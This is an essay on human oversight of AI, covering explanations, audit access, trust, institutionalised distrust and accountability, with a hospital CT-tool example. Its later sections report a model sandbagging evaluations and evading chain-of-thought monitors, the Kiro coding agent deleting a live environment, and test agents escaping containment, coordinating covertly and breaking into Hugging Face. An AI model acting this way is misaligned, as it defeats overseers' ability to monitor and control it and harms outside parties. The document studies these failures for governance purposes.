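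Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75 per cent when it did not. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but it was not significant when they looked only at cases that the model got right, or wrong, in every format. Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one answer too early, yet radiologists who received a list of five from GPT-4 repeated its wrong first choice in 63 to 80 per cent of cases. The model made different mistakes in different formats, so these rates are not directly comparable across formats, but the gap is large.

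Other results are mixed. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 people online to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. The explanations may have improved people's judgement or simply led them to accept more advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants earned a bonus for judging correctly whether an AI's answer was right. Even so, the rate of false trust (belief in a wrong answer) was 41.9 per cent among those who saw the model's full reasoning and 43.6 per cent among those who saw a summary. Each group had only 25 people, so the difference between the two formats means little.

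Explanations seem to help more when people can check them. Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people's reliance on AI depended more on whether they could verify a claim than on whether they had an explanation. They also cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular. Some participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) likewise took logical fallacies in an explanation as a sign that the AI's decision was unreliable. Participants in that study who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. This correlation was fairly small, and it may exist because sceptical people were more willing to look at the evidence.

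For the CT tool, the highlighted region is probably a better explanation than a fluent paragraph, because the radiologist can look at the same pixels and disagree.

### Too much to read

AI agents produce far more to look at than a CT tool does. Mitchell and colleagues credit their co-author Samir Passi with the argument that transparency, as agent developers now practise it, is incompatible with effective oversight. He objects that developers show users whatever the agent can easily display, rather than what a person would need to notice to step in.

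Passi and Singh describe how an agent's screen may show its plan, its written reasoning and a scrolling log of its exchanges with other software. This information is long and scattered, and some of it changes or disappears as the agent revises its plan. The user has to work out which parts matter while the agent keeps working. For example, a log may contain every exchange with an outside tool without helping the user notice that the agent has kept false information from one of them. Reading everything takes up the time the agent was supposed to save, but a user who skims has little chance of catching a mistake, even though she appears to be supervising the agent.

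An experiment with 36 people supports part of this argument. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), participants did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. The researchers recorded what participants did, where they looked and how confident they felt. Participants were often highly confident while missing silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, and others had evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. The experiment shows that people can see a sign of trouble without understanding it. It does not show that a shorter display would have helped, because it varied the agent's errors rather than the amount of information on the screen.

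Passi and Singh want transparency to be "actionable, not exhaustive". A user could click on part of an agent's output to see the steps that led to it. An expert doing risky work might get detailed logs, and a beginner might get alerts and a simple summary.

Someone has to choose the alerts in advance, and nobody can choose an alert for a fault they have not thought of. A summary could also have left out the shortcut that the fruit fly researchers found only by retracing the agent's steps. It would be safer to show the user a selection and keep the complete record for people with time to study it. Passi and Singh allow for this by advising deployers to insist, before adopting an agent, on access to the logs of any incident, rules on how long the builder must keep them, and a right to independent assessment.

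### What an auditor can learn by querying a model

Auditors have time to read such records, but companies often let them do little more than send questions to a model and study the answers. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this *black-box* access and compares it with three other kinds.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it adds |
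|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's outputs for any input the auditor sends | Examples of failure, and how common they are among the inputs tried |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | A more efficient search for failures |
| White-box | The model's learned parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, tests for hidden abilities, and some evidence of how it reaches its outputs |
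| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation and the developer's own test results | The likely cause of a fault, and gaps in the developer's tests |

Querying a model can prove that it fails in a certain way, because one example is enough, but cannot prove that it never does. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 typical requests and sees no dangerous answer. The true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, since the auditor would have about a 5 per cent chance of missing failures that common. At that rate, a million requests a day from the public would produce about 300 dangerous answers. The estimate also assumes that the auditor's requests resemble the public's, but someone trying to misuse the model will search for requests that produce dangerous answers.

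Casper and colleagues describe further limits. An auditor may be unable to tell whether a refusal came from the model or a separate filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. The model's explanations of its own reasons are also often unreliable, as are those of AI agents.

With white-box access, an auditor can train the model a little further and see whether a supposedly removed ability returns. Researchers have undone safety training almost entirely this way, using a small number of harmful examples. An auditor can also look for evidence that a problem is absent. If she suspects that a chatbot changes its answers to please conservative or liberal users, queries alone only let her compare examples, but with white-box access she could test whether the model's internal activity differs at all according to the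 user's stated politics. If it doesn't, she has much stronger evidence that the answers don't depend on the user's politics. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading a model's internal activity are still imperfect.

Later work has mostly refined this argument. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that it lets auditors query any kind of model, repeat their tests easily and observe how the system actually behaves, with less risk of leaking its secrets. The two positions are compatible, because black-box queries could reveal a good deal about bias in a hiring tool, for example through matched CVs, but cannot establish that a powerful model has no dangerous abilities.

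In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add that an auditor needs information about the model and enough time, as well as access to it. They note that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose three access levels. AL1 combines queries with minimal information, which might be enough for a small update. AL2 adds some view of the model's internals and substantial information, for models that are considerably more capable than earlier ones. AL3 gives full access to the model and comprehensive information, for example when the decision to release it depends on the result.

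The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that companies should give evaluators under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which leaves the term undefined. Companies object that deeper access could expose their secrets and take up staff time. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors could work at the company's offices, or send their tests to run on its computers without being able to copy the model. These precautions cost money, but they remove much of the reason for refusing access altogether. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still found that access beyond queries was highly limited and that developers decided who got it.

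An auditor of the CT tool needs more than full access to the model. She could submit her own scans to measure how often the tool misses bleeds on blurred images, and she could check the training data to see whether the maker had included enough patients with earlier surgery. But she would have to talk to the night staff to find out whether anybody at the hospital reads the tool's warnings.

### When written reasoning reveals less

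Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Developers read these steps, usually with the help of other software, to look for signs that a model is about to do something it should not. The method needs few resources and can be used while the model is running, but it works only if the steps reveal what the model is doing.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that this was less true of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than of its predecessor. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which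 it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. It also found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. Still, it concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

According to Fortune (2026), several outside experts feared that a design OpenAI had used in Astra would become normal, and that other companies would extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning open to monitoring.

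Astra's results weaken the part of the record that the model writes about itself and any explanation that draws on it. The rest of the record is unaffected, because software outside the model can log which files an agent changed and which websites it contacted. Documentation and disclosure do not depend on the chain of thought either, and OpenAI's report is an example of disclosure.

An auditor's ability to detect deliberate underperformance depends on their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues say that reading the chain of thought can help an evaluator distinguish a model that cannot do a task from one that is underperforming. If a model can hide deliberate underperformance, an auditor who sees only its answers and written reasoning may underestimate what it can do. An auditor who can train the model further, or examine its internal activity, has other ways to check.

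### Seeing, knowing and acting

*Seeing without Knowing* (Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, 2018) raises a fundamental objection to relying on transparency to hold algorithms to account, which is that people may see a system without knowing how it works, or know how it works without having the power to change it. A company can publish so much that the important facts are hard to find. Even an expert who reads the code may not understand a system that keeps changing and whose behaviour depends on the people using it. Publishing a fault may change nothing if the people who learn of it have no power over those responsible. Ananny and Crawford also object that transparency often leaves individuals to find, interpret and act on problems by themselves.

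Much of the evidence since then supports Ananny and Crawford. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had evidence of a defect but misread it. New York's bias audits give job applicants a figure but almost no way to get a biased tool fixed. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at how its people and technology relate, as well as inside it.

Advocates of distributed oversight can reply that the objection applies mainly to a single person who is expected to understand everything. If several people share the work, each needs to see only what her own decision requires. The radiologist doesn't have to understand the model's parameters to reject a false alarm, and the engineer who repairs the model doesn't have to know the patient's name. Each person is more likely to understand the information she gets, because there is less of it and she has the training to use it. Sharing the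 work also gets information to people with the power to act on it, provided that the hospital and the maker send it to them.

The reply works well for faults that people expect, but less well for a fault that falls between two jobs, like the one behind the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, where each department could see its own decisions but not how they combined. The maker may also leave out facts that would embarrass it if it alone decides what the hospital needs to know. Each person therefore needs a way to ask for more information than she normally sees, and should have to pass on problems she cannot deal with herself. When the radiologist finds a missed bleed on a scan from the new scanner, she should be able to report it in a few seconds. The safety team should be able to obtain the maker's test results for that scanner without first proving that the model is at fault.

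## Does oversight require trust or distrust?

A hospital that can demand the maker's test results does not have to take the maker's word for them. That looks like distrust, but Laux points out that EU legislators wanted the AI Act, including its oversight rules, to increase people's trust in AI. They expected people who trust a technology to use it more and so benefit from it. Whether checking makers conflicts with increasing trust depends on what trust means, and researchers use the word in at least three ways.

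### Reliance, not checking, or goodwill

In research on automation, trust usually means an attitude. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses John Lee and Katrina See's well-known definition, on which a person trusts an agent if she expects it to help her achieve her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Such trust can be too high or too low, and it is *calibrated* when her reliance on a system or person matches how reliable they are. A radiologist with calibrated trust in the CT tool would rely on a negative result more when the image was sharp than when the patient had moved.

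A radiologist who uses an AI tool to read scans needs to judge which of its results to accept, as well as how many. Suppose the tool is right about 90 of every 100 scans, and she accepts 90 of its results and rejects ten. Her reliance seems to match its reliability, but if she chooses the ten at random, she will on average reject nine correct results and only one wrong one. To do better, she needs evidence about which kinds of result tend to be wrong. Oversight can supply it, for example when a colleague rereads unflagged scans or compares the tool's misses on different scanners. Her trust in particular results therefore depends on oversight. As that trust grows, checks can become less frequent, but they must continue because the evidence goes out of date whenever the maker updates the model.

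Other people use "trust" to mean not checking. In that sense, a person cannot both trust and oversee the same output, but she can trust one thing and check another. For example, a radiologist may check an AI tool's findings but trust the IT department to look after the server that runs it.

In practice, trust makes people less likely to check an AI system's work, but some still do. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for reviewing research literature that requires users to verify its work at set points. After a short session with it, 22 of 63 people said they would accept its summaries and reports without further checks. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), people were more willing to hand over control on tasks where they trusted the AI more than they usually did. But some wanted to keep oversight despite high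 trust, and others were willing to delegate fully despite low trust. Some of the clinicians interviewed for *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* described their attitude as "trust, but verify". A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists check an AI tool's output should therefore measure how often they do, because it could not learn this from a survey of their trust.

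Trust can also mean counting on someone's goodwill, which is how the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished it from mere reliance in her essay *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Immanuel Kant's neighbours supposedly relied on his daily walk to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. A patient who trusts her radiologist expects the radiologist to care what happens to her, and would feel betrayed to learn that the radiologist had signed the report without looking at the scan.

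If trust requires goodwill, nobody can trust the CT tool, because it has none. Mark Ryan argued in 2020 that AI can be reliable but not trustworthy, since it has no emotions and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He also warned that talk of "trustworthy AI" distracts from the responsibility of the people who develop and use it. His critics reply that trust doesn't always require goodwill. Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023), for example, argue that an AI system is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet the obligations that come with its function. On their account, a tool for finding bleeds would be trustworthy if it dependably found them.

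This dispute makes little difference to how anyone should test the tool, since both sides want to know how often it misses bleeds. It matters more for assessing the people around the tool, because Ryan's view directs attention to whether the maker reports faults honestly and whether the hospital acts on them. A maker that hides its failures can still produce a reliable tool, so someone has to check both the tool and the maker. Participants in *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022) considered human experts more morally trustworthy than AI but less capable. A patient might therefore feel reassured by a radiologist's good intentions when what matters is whether the radiologist can spot the tool's errors.

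### Rules that expect overseers to fail

Laux proposes building distrust into the rules so that people can trust the overseers at less risk. He takes this idea of *institutionalised distrust* from two writers on democracy, John Braithwaite and Piotr Sztompka. Braithwaite gives the example of the jury, which has twelve members instead of one partly because any single juror might be corrupt. Sztompka lists twelve principles of democracy that work in a similar way, including regular elections, independent courts and limits on each institution's powers. These principles assume that officials may fail or abuse their power, which gives citizens a kind of insurance if they decide to trust those officials. Sztompka calls this the "paradox of democracy".

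Suppose a patient cannot judge whether her radiologist reads scans carefully. The hospital assumes that some radiologists don't, so it has a colleague reread a random sample of every radiologist's scans. A careless radiologist is then more likely to improve or lose the job, and the hospital finds some of the mistakes in time to treat the patients affected. The patient's trust is more likely to be justified, and she loses less if it isn't. Nobody has to suspect her radiologist in particular, because the hospital checks all of them.

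Laux separates whether an arrangement deserves trust from whether people trust it. Rules can directly improve only the first, and he hopes the second will follow. He condenses Sztompka's list into six principles, which address two possible weaknesses of overseers, lack of competence and bad incentives.

*Justification* requires an institution to explain why it uses an AI system and to show that its overseers can do their job. The hospital would have to test its radiologists with the tool before relying on them to catch its errors. The evidence should match the role, so an outside auditor might need to show skill in statistics but not a full medical education. Laux warns that justification works better for safety than for values such as fairness, where a written justification can create a false impression of certainty.

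The principle of *periodical mandates* limits how long an overseer serves. It applies mainly to people who review decisions afterwards, such as the auditor of the CT tool, who might have to leave after three years. Rotation makes auditors more independent but less familiar with the system, so Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

Collective decisions make it harder for one person's bad motives to determine the outcome. They may also improve judgement, if the members know different things and their errors cancel out. Suppose the hospital has to decide whether to suspend the tool, and the safety officer, a senior radiologist and an outside statistician would each be right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). In practice they may copy one another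 or become more extreme as they talk, so the hospital should probably ask each for a written opinion before they meet.

Laux argues that two people are almost always too few to gain accuracy in this way, and that the AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification should require a third person if its purpose is better judgement. Requiring two people to agree can still reduce false matches, but it also leads to more true matches being rejected, because either person can block a match.

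Under the principle of *limited competence of institutions*, where "competence" means legal power rather than skill, no overseer should be able to take over the whole process or judge its own work. For example, the hospital's safety team could suspend the tool, but if the team ignored a warning, someone else would investigate. Laux expects technical skill to make this difficult, because other institutions tend to defer to whichever one understands the technology best. He proposes having several overseers with similar skill who can check one another.

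*Justiciability and accountability* let the people affected challenge a decision and the oversight behind it. If the hospital sends a patient home with a missed bleed, she should be able to complain to someone outside the radiology department and, if that fails, have a court hear her claim. She will also need records of what the tool and the radiologist did to show where the oversight failed.

*Transparency* here applies to the overseers as well as the AI system. The hospital should say whether a radiologist reads each scan or only approves the tool's result, and whether she uses other AI tools to check it. It should also publish its staff's test results in terms patients can understand, for example in a sentence on its website saying how many of the last 100 test bleeds they caught.

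Laux expects all the principles that apply to a given overseer to improve her incentives. He is less certain about their effect on competence, and thinks rotation could reduce it. He argues for these conclusions but does not test them. The Gujarat experiment with auditors supports the general idea that rules can improve incentives, but it does not show that all six principles would work together in a hospital.

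### Why a human's presence reassures people

Transparency about the overseer matters because people often assume that a human makes a system safer. Laux cites an online experiment by Naomi Aoki (2021), which found that people initially trusted an AI system more if they knew a human was in the loop. Human involvement can increase trust even when it is limited to training. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) found that when an AI made the decision, participants trusted it more if people had trained it than if the training was automated. When a human made the decision, it made no difference who had trained the AI.

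In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* lists reasons for this reaction. People may think that a human can catch errors, consider their circumstances, explain the result, change her mind or take responsibility. Any of these beliefs could be true, but a person's presence alone does not guarantee it.

The best evidence comes from a German savings bank. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) first trained a model to advise on investments in personal loans. Bankers saw its advice and made the final recommendations. The bankers changed the kind of advice customers would receive but not its average quality. Customers visiting the bank then made their own decisions about investing money they had been given, before receiving advice from one of three randomly assigned sources: the AI alone, a banker working with the AI, or the same banker's advice without mention of AI.

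Customers followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. They followed it about equally whether or not they knew the banker had used AI, which suggests that they weren't responding to the combined strengths of human and machine. A further online experiment suggested that the banker's involvement was emotionally reassuring. The reassurance did no harm here, because customers who followed the advice ended up better off. But it has little to do with the quality of the advice, so it could make people follow bad advice just as readily.

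Other studies show that adding a human doesn't always increase trust. In *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026), people read identical investment reports that differed only in their stated source. They found the report least credible when it was attributed to AI under human supervision, although the differences were small and did not affect how they invested. In a follow-up experiment, the belief that someone competent had reviewed the work mattered most. The danger of misplaced trust therefore remains, since an organisation can give the impression of a competent review without carrying one out.

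Trust in a human working with an AI also depends on what people would have otherwise. The human may reassure people if the alternative is an AI alone, but adding an AI may worry patients who would otherwise see only a doctor. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* cites an experiment by Chen and Cui with 1,762 American adults, in which people trusted a doctor less if the description mentioned AI assistance.

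How a doctor uses AI may affect patients' trust as much as whether she uses it. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, asked members of the German public to imagine being patients at eye consultations. In the first experiment, with 489 people, average trust in the doctor's decision was 5.37 out of 7 when the AI only highlighted features of an image, and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. A second experiment, with 570 people, found no such drop in trust if the doctor assessed the images herself before looking at the AI's suggestion.

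Sterz and colleagues mention the same precaution against anchoring, so patients seem to value a practice that may also improve oversight. Overseers may like it less. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) cites a study in which people relied less on an AI if they had to decide before seeing its recommendation, but preferred and trusted designs that didn't require this. A hospital that chose its software based on radiologists' preferences might therefore buy the version that gives patients less reason for confidence.

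Oversight in name only can be worse than none, because a human's presence can raise trust without improving decisions. Suppose an AI tool gives 20 wrong results in every 1,000, and 30 per cent of patients ask for a second reading, which always finds the error. If patients with wrong results ask as often as everyone else, second readings correct six of the errors and leave 14. Now suppose the hospital has a doctor sign every result without looking at it. If this reassures patients so that only 10 per cent ask for a second reading, second readings correct two errors and leave 18, four more than without the doctor.

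The size of this effect in real hospitals is unknown. Some reassurance may be useful, since a signature might persuade patients who distrust a very accurate tool to accept treatment they need. But the hospital would then be misleading patients for their own good, and it would have to be sure that the tool deserved their trust. If it had good evidence of that, it could show them the evidence instead.

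### What distrust costs

Checking overseers' work takes time that radiologists could spend on patients. Suppose a hospital has 100 unflagged head scans a day, and a second radiologist spends 50 minutes a day rereading five of them. If one unflagged scan in 500 contains a bleed that everyone missed, she will find one about every 100 days. She could find more by concentrating on blurred scans, but her results would be a worse measure of the hospital's overall miss rate. Most of her work therefore measures the risk without directly helping a patient, and hospital managers may find that hard to justify when patients are waiting.

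Testing whether the rules themselves work also takes time. On an Oxford Internet Institute podcast, Laux said he would like researchers to evaluate every oversight policy before anyone relied on it, but accepted that many businesses could not wait that long.

Overseers may also duplicate each other's work. The hospital's safety team, an accreditation body and the regulator might each ask for the tool's alerts in a different format. A shared record would save effort, but all three could then miss the same problems, so each should still collect a little evidence of its own.

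The harm to morale is harder to estimate. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player decide how much to give another. The recipient could either require a minimum or leave the choice open. Most players gave less when the recipient imposed a minimum, and many saw it as a sign of distrust. Professional overseers differ from these players because they have duties to patients and expect some supervision. Still, a radiologist who feels under suspicion might do only what the hospital measures. She might also stop reporting her own near misses, which the safety team may have no other way to discover.

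Distributed oversight needs some trust between overseers. A hospital, for example, could encourage this trust by applying the same checks to everyone, including senior staff, and by using honest reports of mistakes to improve the system rather than to punish people. It could still discipline someone who concealed an error or repeatedly ignored the rules.

Openness about failures can also reduce public trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), people trusted a human adviser less, and were less willing to use her again, when her work contained errors. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people trusted government less when they learned about the tensions in delegating tasks to AI, although hearing about AI's benefits for routine tasks had increased their trust. These findings complicate Sztompka's paradox, because the checks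 that make an institution more trustworthy also reveal its faults.

Checking can strengthen trust when it confirms what the expert said. Most of the patients interviewed for *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* said that consulting an AI had maintained or increased their trust in their doctors, because the AI either agreed with the doctors or explained the doctors' reasoning more clearly. These patients may have been overconfident, since an AI and a doctor can make the same mistake. But the interviews suggest that people don't always take checking as an insult or a warning.

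If a hospital publishes its miss rate and trust falls to a more realistic level, patients are better informed, even if the hospital is worse off. But if only one hospital publishes, it could lose patients to another that misses more bleeds. Disclosure rules should therefore apply to all hospitals, and the figures should account for the difficulty of each hospital's cases.

Institutionalised distrust can avoid the endless series of checks that it, like auditing, seems to require. One way is to make each further check smaller. Another is to have several equally skilled overseers, as Laux proposes, because they can check one another without anyone above them, provided that they don't all depend on the same company for money.

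### From public bodies to firms

Laux designed his principles mainly for public institutions but thinks they can also be useful in the private sector. Some transfer easily. A company can test its overseers, rotate its auditors and let a panel make important decisions. Meta's Oversight Board, for example, hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts on Facebook and Instagram. Panels of five members from different backgrounds review the cases, so the board combines an appeal with a collective decision. In 2022 it restored a cartoon about the Colombian police that Meta's partly automated system had removed.

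However, a company that voluntarily creates such a body may be able to narrow its powers or close it, while courts and elections usually have stronger legal protection. Companies can also refuse to publish information they consider a trade secret. Customers can sometimes leave a company they distrust, but a patient who arrives by ambulance cannot compare CT tools. Justiciability and transparency therefore probably need legal support when the overseer works for a private firm.

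Laux also suggests that competition between providers of oversight could limit their power. His example is the rivalry between Airbus, which let its automated flight systems override pilots in some situations, and Boeing, which let pilots override the automation. The comparison is not very close, because aircraft makers compete to sell to airlines that want safe planes, while auditors may compete for work from companies that want favourable reports.

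A public hospital could bring some of these principles into the private sector through its contracts, much as Passi and Singh advise deployers of AI agents to do. Before buying the CT tool, it could insist on choosing the auditor itself and on being told about any serious fault found elsewhere. A small hospital might lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but a national health service or a group of hospitals buying together probably would have it.

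## Who answers when shared oversight fails?

A hospital's contract with the maker of the CT tool can settle who must report a fault. It is harder to say who should answer for a missed bleed when the hospital, the maker, an auditor and a regulator all oversee the tool. The radiologist may say that the lack of an alert reassured her, and the hospital may say that it followed the maker's instructions. The maker may point to the regulator's approval, and the regulator to the maker's test results. All of these claims could be true, so a critic of distributed oversight can object that sharing oversight this widely leaves no one accountable for the system.

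The objection is partly practical, since the patient may be unable to find out who was at fault. But perhaps nobody was, because each person did her job acceptably and the harm came from how the jobs fitted together. People who do not expect to answer for a harm may also take less care to prevent it. Putting one person in charge seems to avoid these problems, because everyone knows in advance whom to blame.

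### Many hands and one scapegoat

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the outcome. Thompson argued for judging each official by what she contributed, what she could have known and how free she was to act differently. He thought it wrong to blame only the person at the top, who may have known little about the decision, or to blame everyone equally.

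Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards and poor testing all contributed, so no single mistake explained the injuries. Nissenbaum also thought people too readily accept software bugs as inevitable, blame the computer, and allow companies to own software without accepting liability for it.

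Slota, Fleischmann and colleagues (2023), in *Many hands make many fingers to point*, interviewed 26 people who work on AI in research, law and policy. The interviewees thought it hard to hold anyone accountable for an AI system when so many parties design, develop, deploy and regulate it. People who don't understand the system well also can't challenge it when it affects their lives. Slota and colleagues therefore want designers to build systems that people can question and adjust. The study collected experts' opinions and did not measure how often accountability fails. The remedy could help a job applicant get an error corrected, but it would not establish who should have prevented the error.

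When an automated system fails, the blame can also fall on one person who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the company behind it.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) explains how legal liability for the Uber crash in Arizona fell on the safety driver alone. Uber settled with the victim's family out of court, and prosecutors said the company was not criminally liable.

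Amazon's response to an outage in December 2025 may be another example. According to *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026), an engineer used Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, to fix a defect in a live service. The agent deleted and rebuilt the whole environment, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because the engineer's permissions had been too broad. The company required two people to approve such changes when human engineers made them, but had not extended the rule to AI agents. Medsker and Virmani argue that no human could have prevented the failure. That may be true of when the agent acted, but somebody could have limited its permissions beforehand, and blaming the engineer is fair only if setting those limits was part of the engineer's job.

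Naming a single overseer does not reliably solve the problem of many hands. People know whom to blame, but they may blame the wrong person, and focusing on her can keep them from asking what the designers and managers did.

### Duties, causes, blame and liability

Porter and colleagues adapt a scheme from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish four meanings of the question "Who is responsible?" The table applies their distinctions to a bleed that the CT tool missed.

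| Kind of responsibility | When someone has it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | A task, or a moral or legal duty, comes with her position | The maker's safety manager has to warn hospitals about known faults |
| Causal | Her act or omission helped to bring about the harm | An engineer chose training data with too few scans from the hospital's type of scanner |
| Moral | She was a cause, acted freely and could have foreseen the result; to deserve blame, she must also have fallen short of a duty | The safety manager read several reports of missed bleeds and told nobody |
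| Legal liability | She, or her organisation, meets the law's conditions for punishment or compensation | The maker has to compensate the patient because its employee was negligent |

Porter and colleagues identify causes with the "NESS" test, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. Many people's actions can meet this test for the same harm. The engineer's choice of data may have helped cause the missed bleed, but she deserves no blame if nobody could have known that hospitals would use that scanner.

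A person with a duty does not automatically deserve blame when something goes wrong. Porter and colleagues criticise a UNESCO recommendation that ethical responsibility and liability should "always" fall on people according to their role in an AI system's life cycle. They argue that a duty is fair only if it is clear, suits the situation, doesn't demand too much and doesn't conflict with the person's other duties. For example, it is unreasonable to expect someone to take over a self-driving car safely in under ten seconds. It is also unfair for a hospital to tell a radiologist to check every scan carefully but leave her no time to do so.

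Adding more parties to oversight doesn't have to reduce each one's responsibility, though the objection to distributed oversight assumes it does. If the maker must warn hospitals about a fault and the hospital must pass the warning on to its staff, each has a whole duty of its own. Should both fail, the hospital's failure does not make the maker's any smaller. Similarly, a radiologist must still read scans with full care when a second will reread them, even if she is tempted to rely on the second reading.

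Responsibility is more likely to get lost when the duty is vague. If five people are jointly responsible for "the safety of the tool", each can plausibly claim to have contributed. If one of them has to tell every hospital about a confirmed fault within two days, it is easy to check whether she did. In discussing how to describe events, Porter and colleagues similarly point out that it is harder to say who is responsible for a system's safety in general than for one decision about it.

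Even when duties are clear and everyone performs their own, harm can occur because nobody had the duty that would have prevented it. Stahl (2023), in *Embedding responsibility in intelligent systems*, argues that a network of people, organisations and machines cannot itself be responsible, because it has no awareness and cannot respond to punishment. He proposes *meta-responsibility*, which means considering what responsibilities people need so that somebody is always answerable for what the network does.

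For the CT tool, the hospital could make its clinical director responsible for checking that the separate duties fit together. If a warning then got lost because nobody had the job of passing it on, the director would have to explain why. Some harms would still be nobody's fault, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen them. A patient harmed this way might deserve compensation, which the law can sometimes provide without finding anyone to blame.

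### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The table shows what people knew and did. Most of it comes from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer accompanying technical report. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* describes what Hugging Face disclosed.

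| Date | Who noticed or learned something | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the board | They advised that there was no need to stop the test |
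| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | They secured and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face was under attack | OpenAI did not notice |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | It had also reported the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the disclosure | It contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected its own data |
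| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI's investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same attack |
| 21 July | The public learned that OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI published a statement |

People at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack and again two weeks before it. The team in May and the on-call staff in June had some of the relevant knowledge. The leaders in July had the authority to keep the tests switched off, but did not understand what the agents had been doing. As with the hospital's new scanner, no one person seems to have had both the knowledge and the power to prevent the harm. But all these people worked for the same company, so leaving oversight to a single organisation would not have avoided the problem of many hands.

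Factors outside OpenAI also contributed to the attack. The agents exploited unknown flaws in another firm's software and used credentials that Hugging Face customers had left in public. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), most of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had impossible tasks, which the test's developers had not intended. Inside OpenAI, training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles, and these tests lacked the safeguards that the company used for customers.

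Under the NESS test, all of these could count as causes, but they are not equally to blame. A customer who carelessly exposed a password could not have foreseen that hundreds of AI agents would use it in a coordinated attack. OpenAI chose to run a hacking test with reduced safeguards, so it had the clearest duty to contain the test. Its staff had also seen agents go online without permission. The attack easily meets the tracing condition of meaningful human control because people at OpenAI built and tested the models, but meeting that condition does not settle who should have stopped the test.

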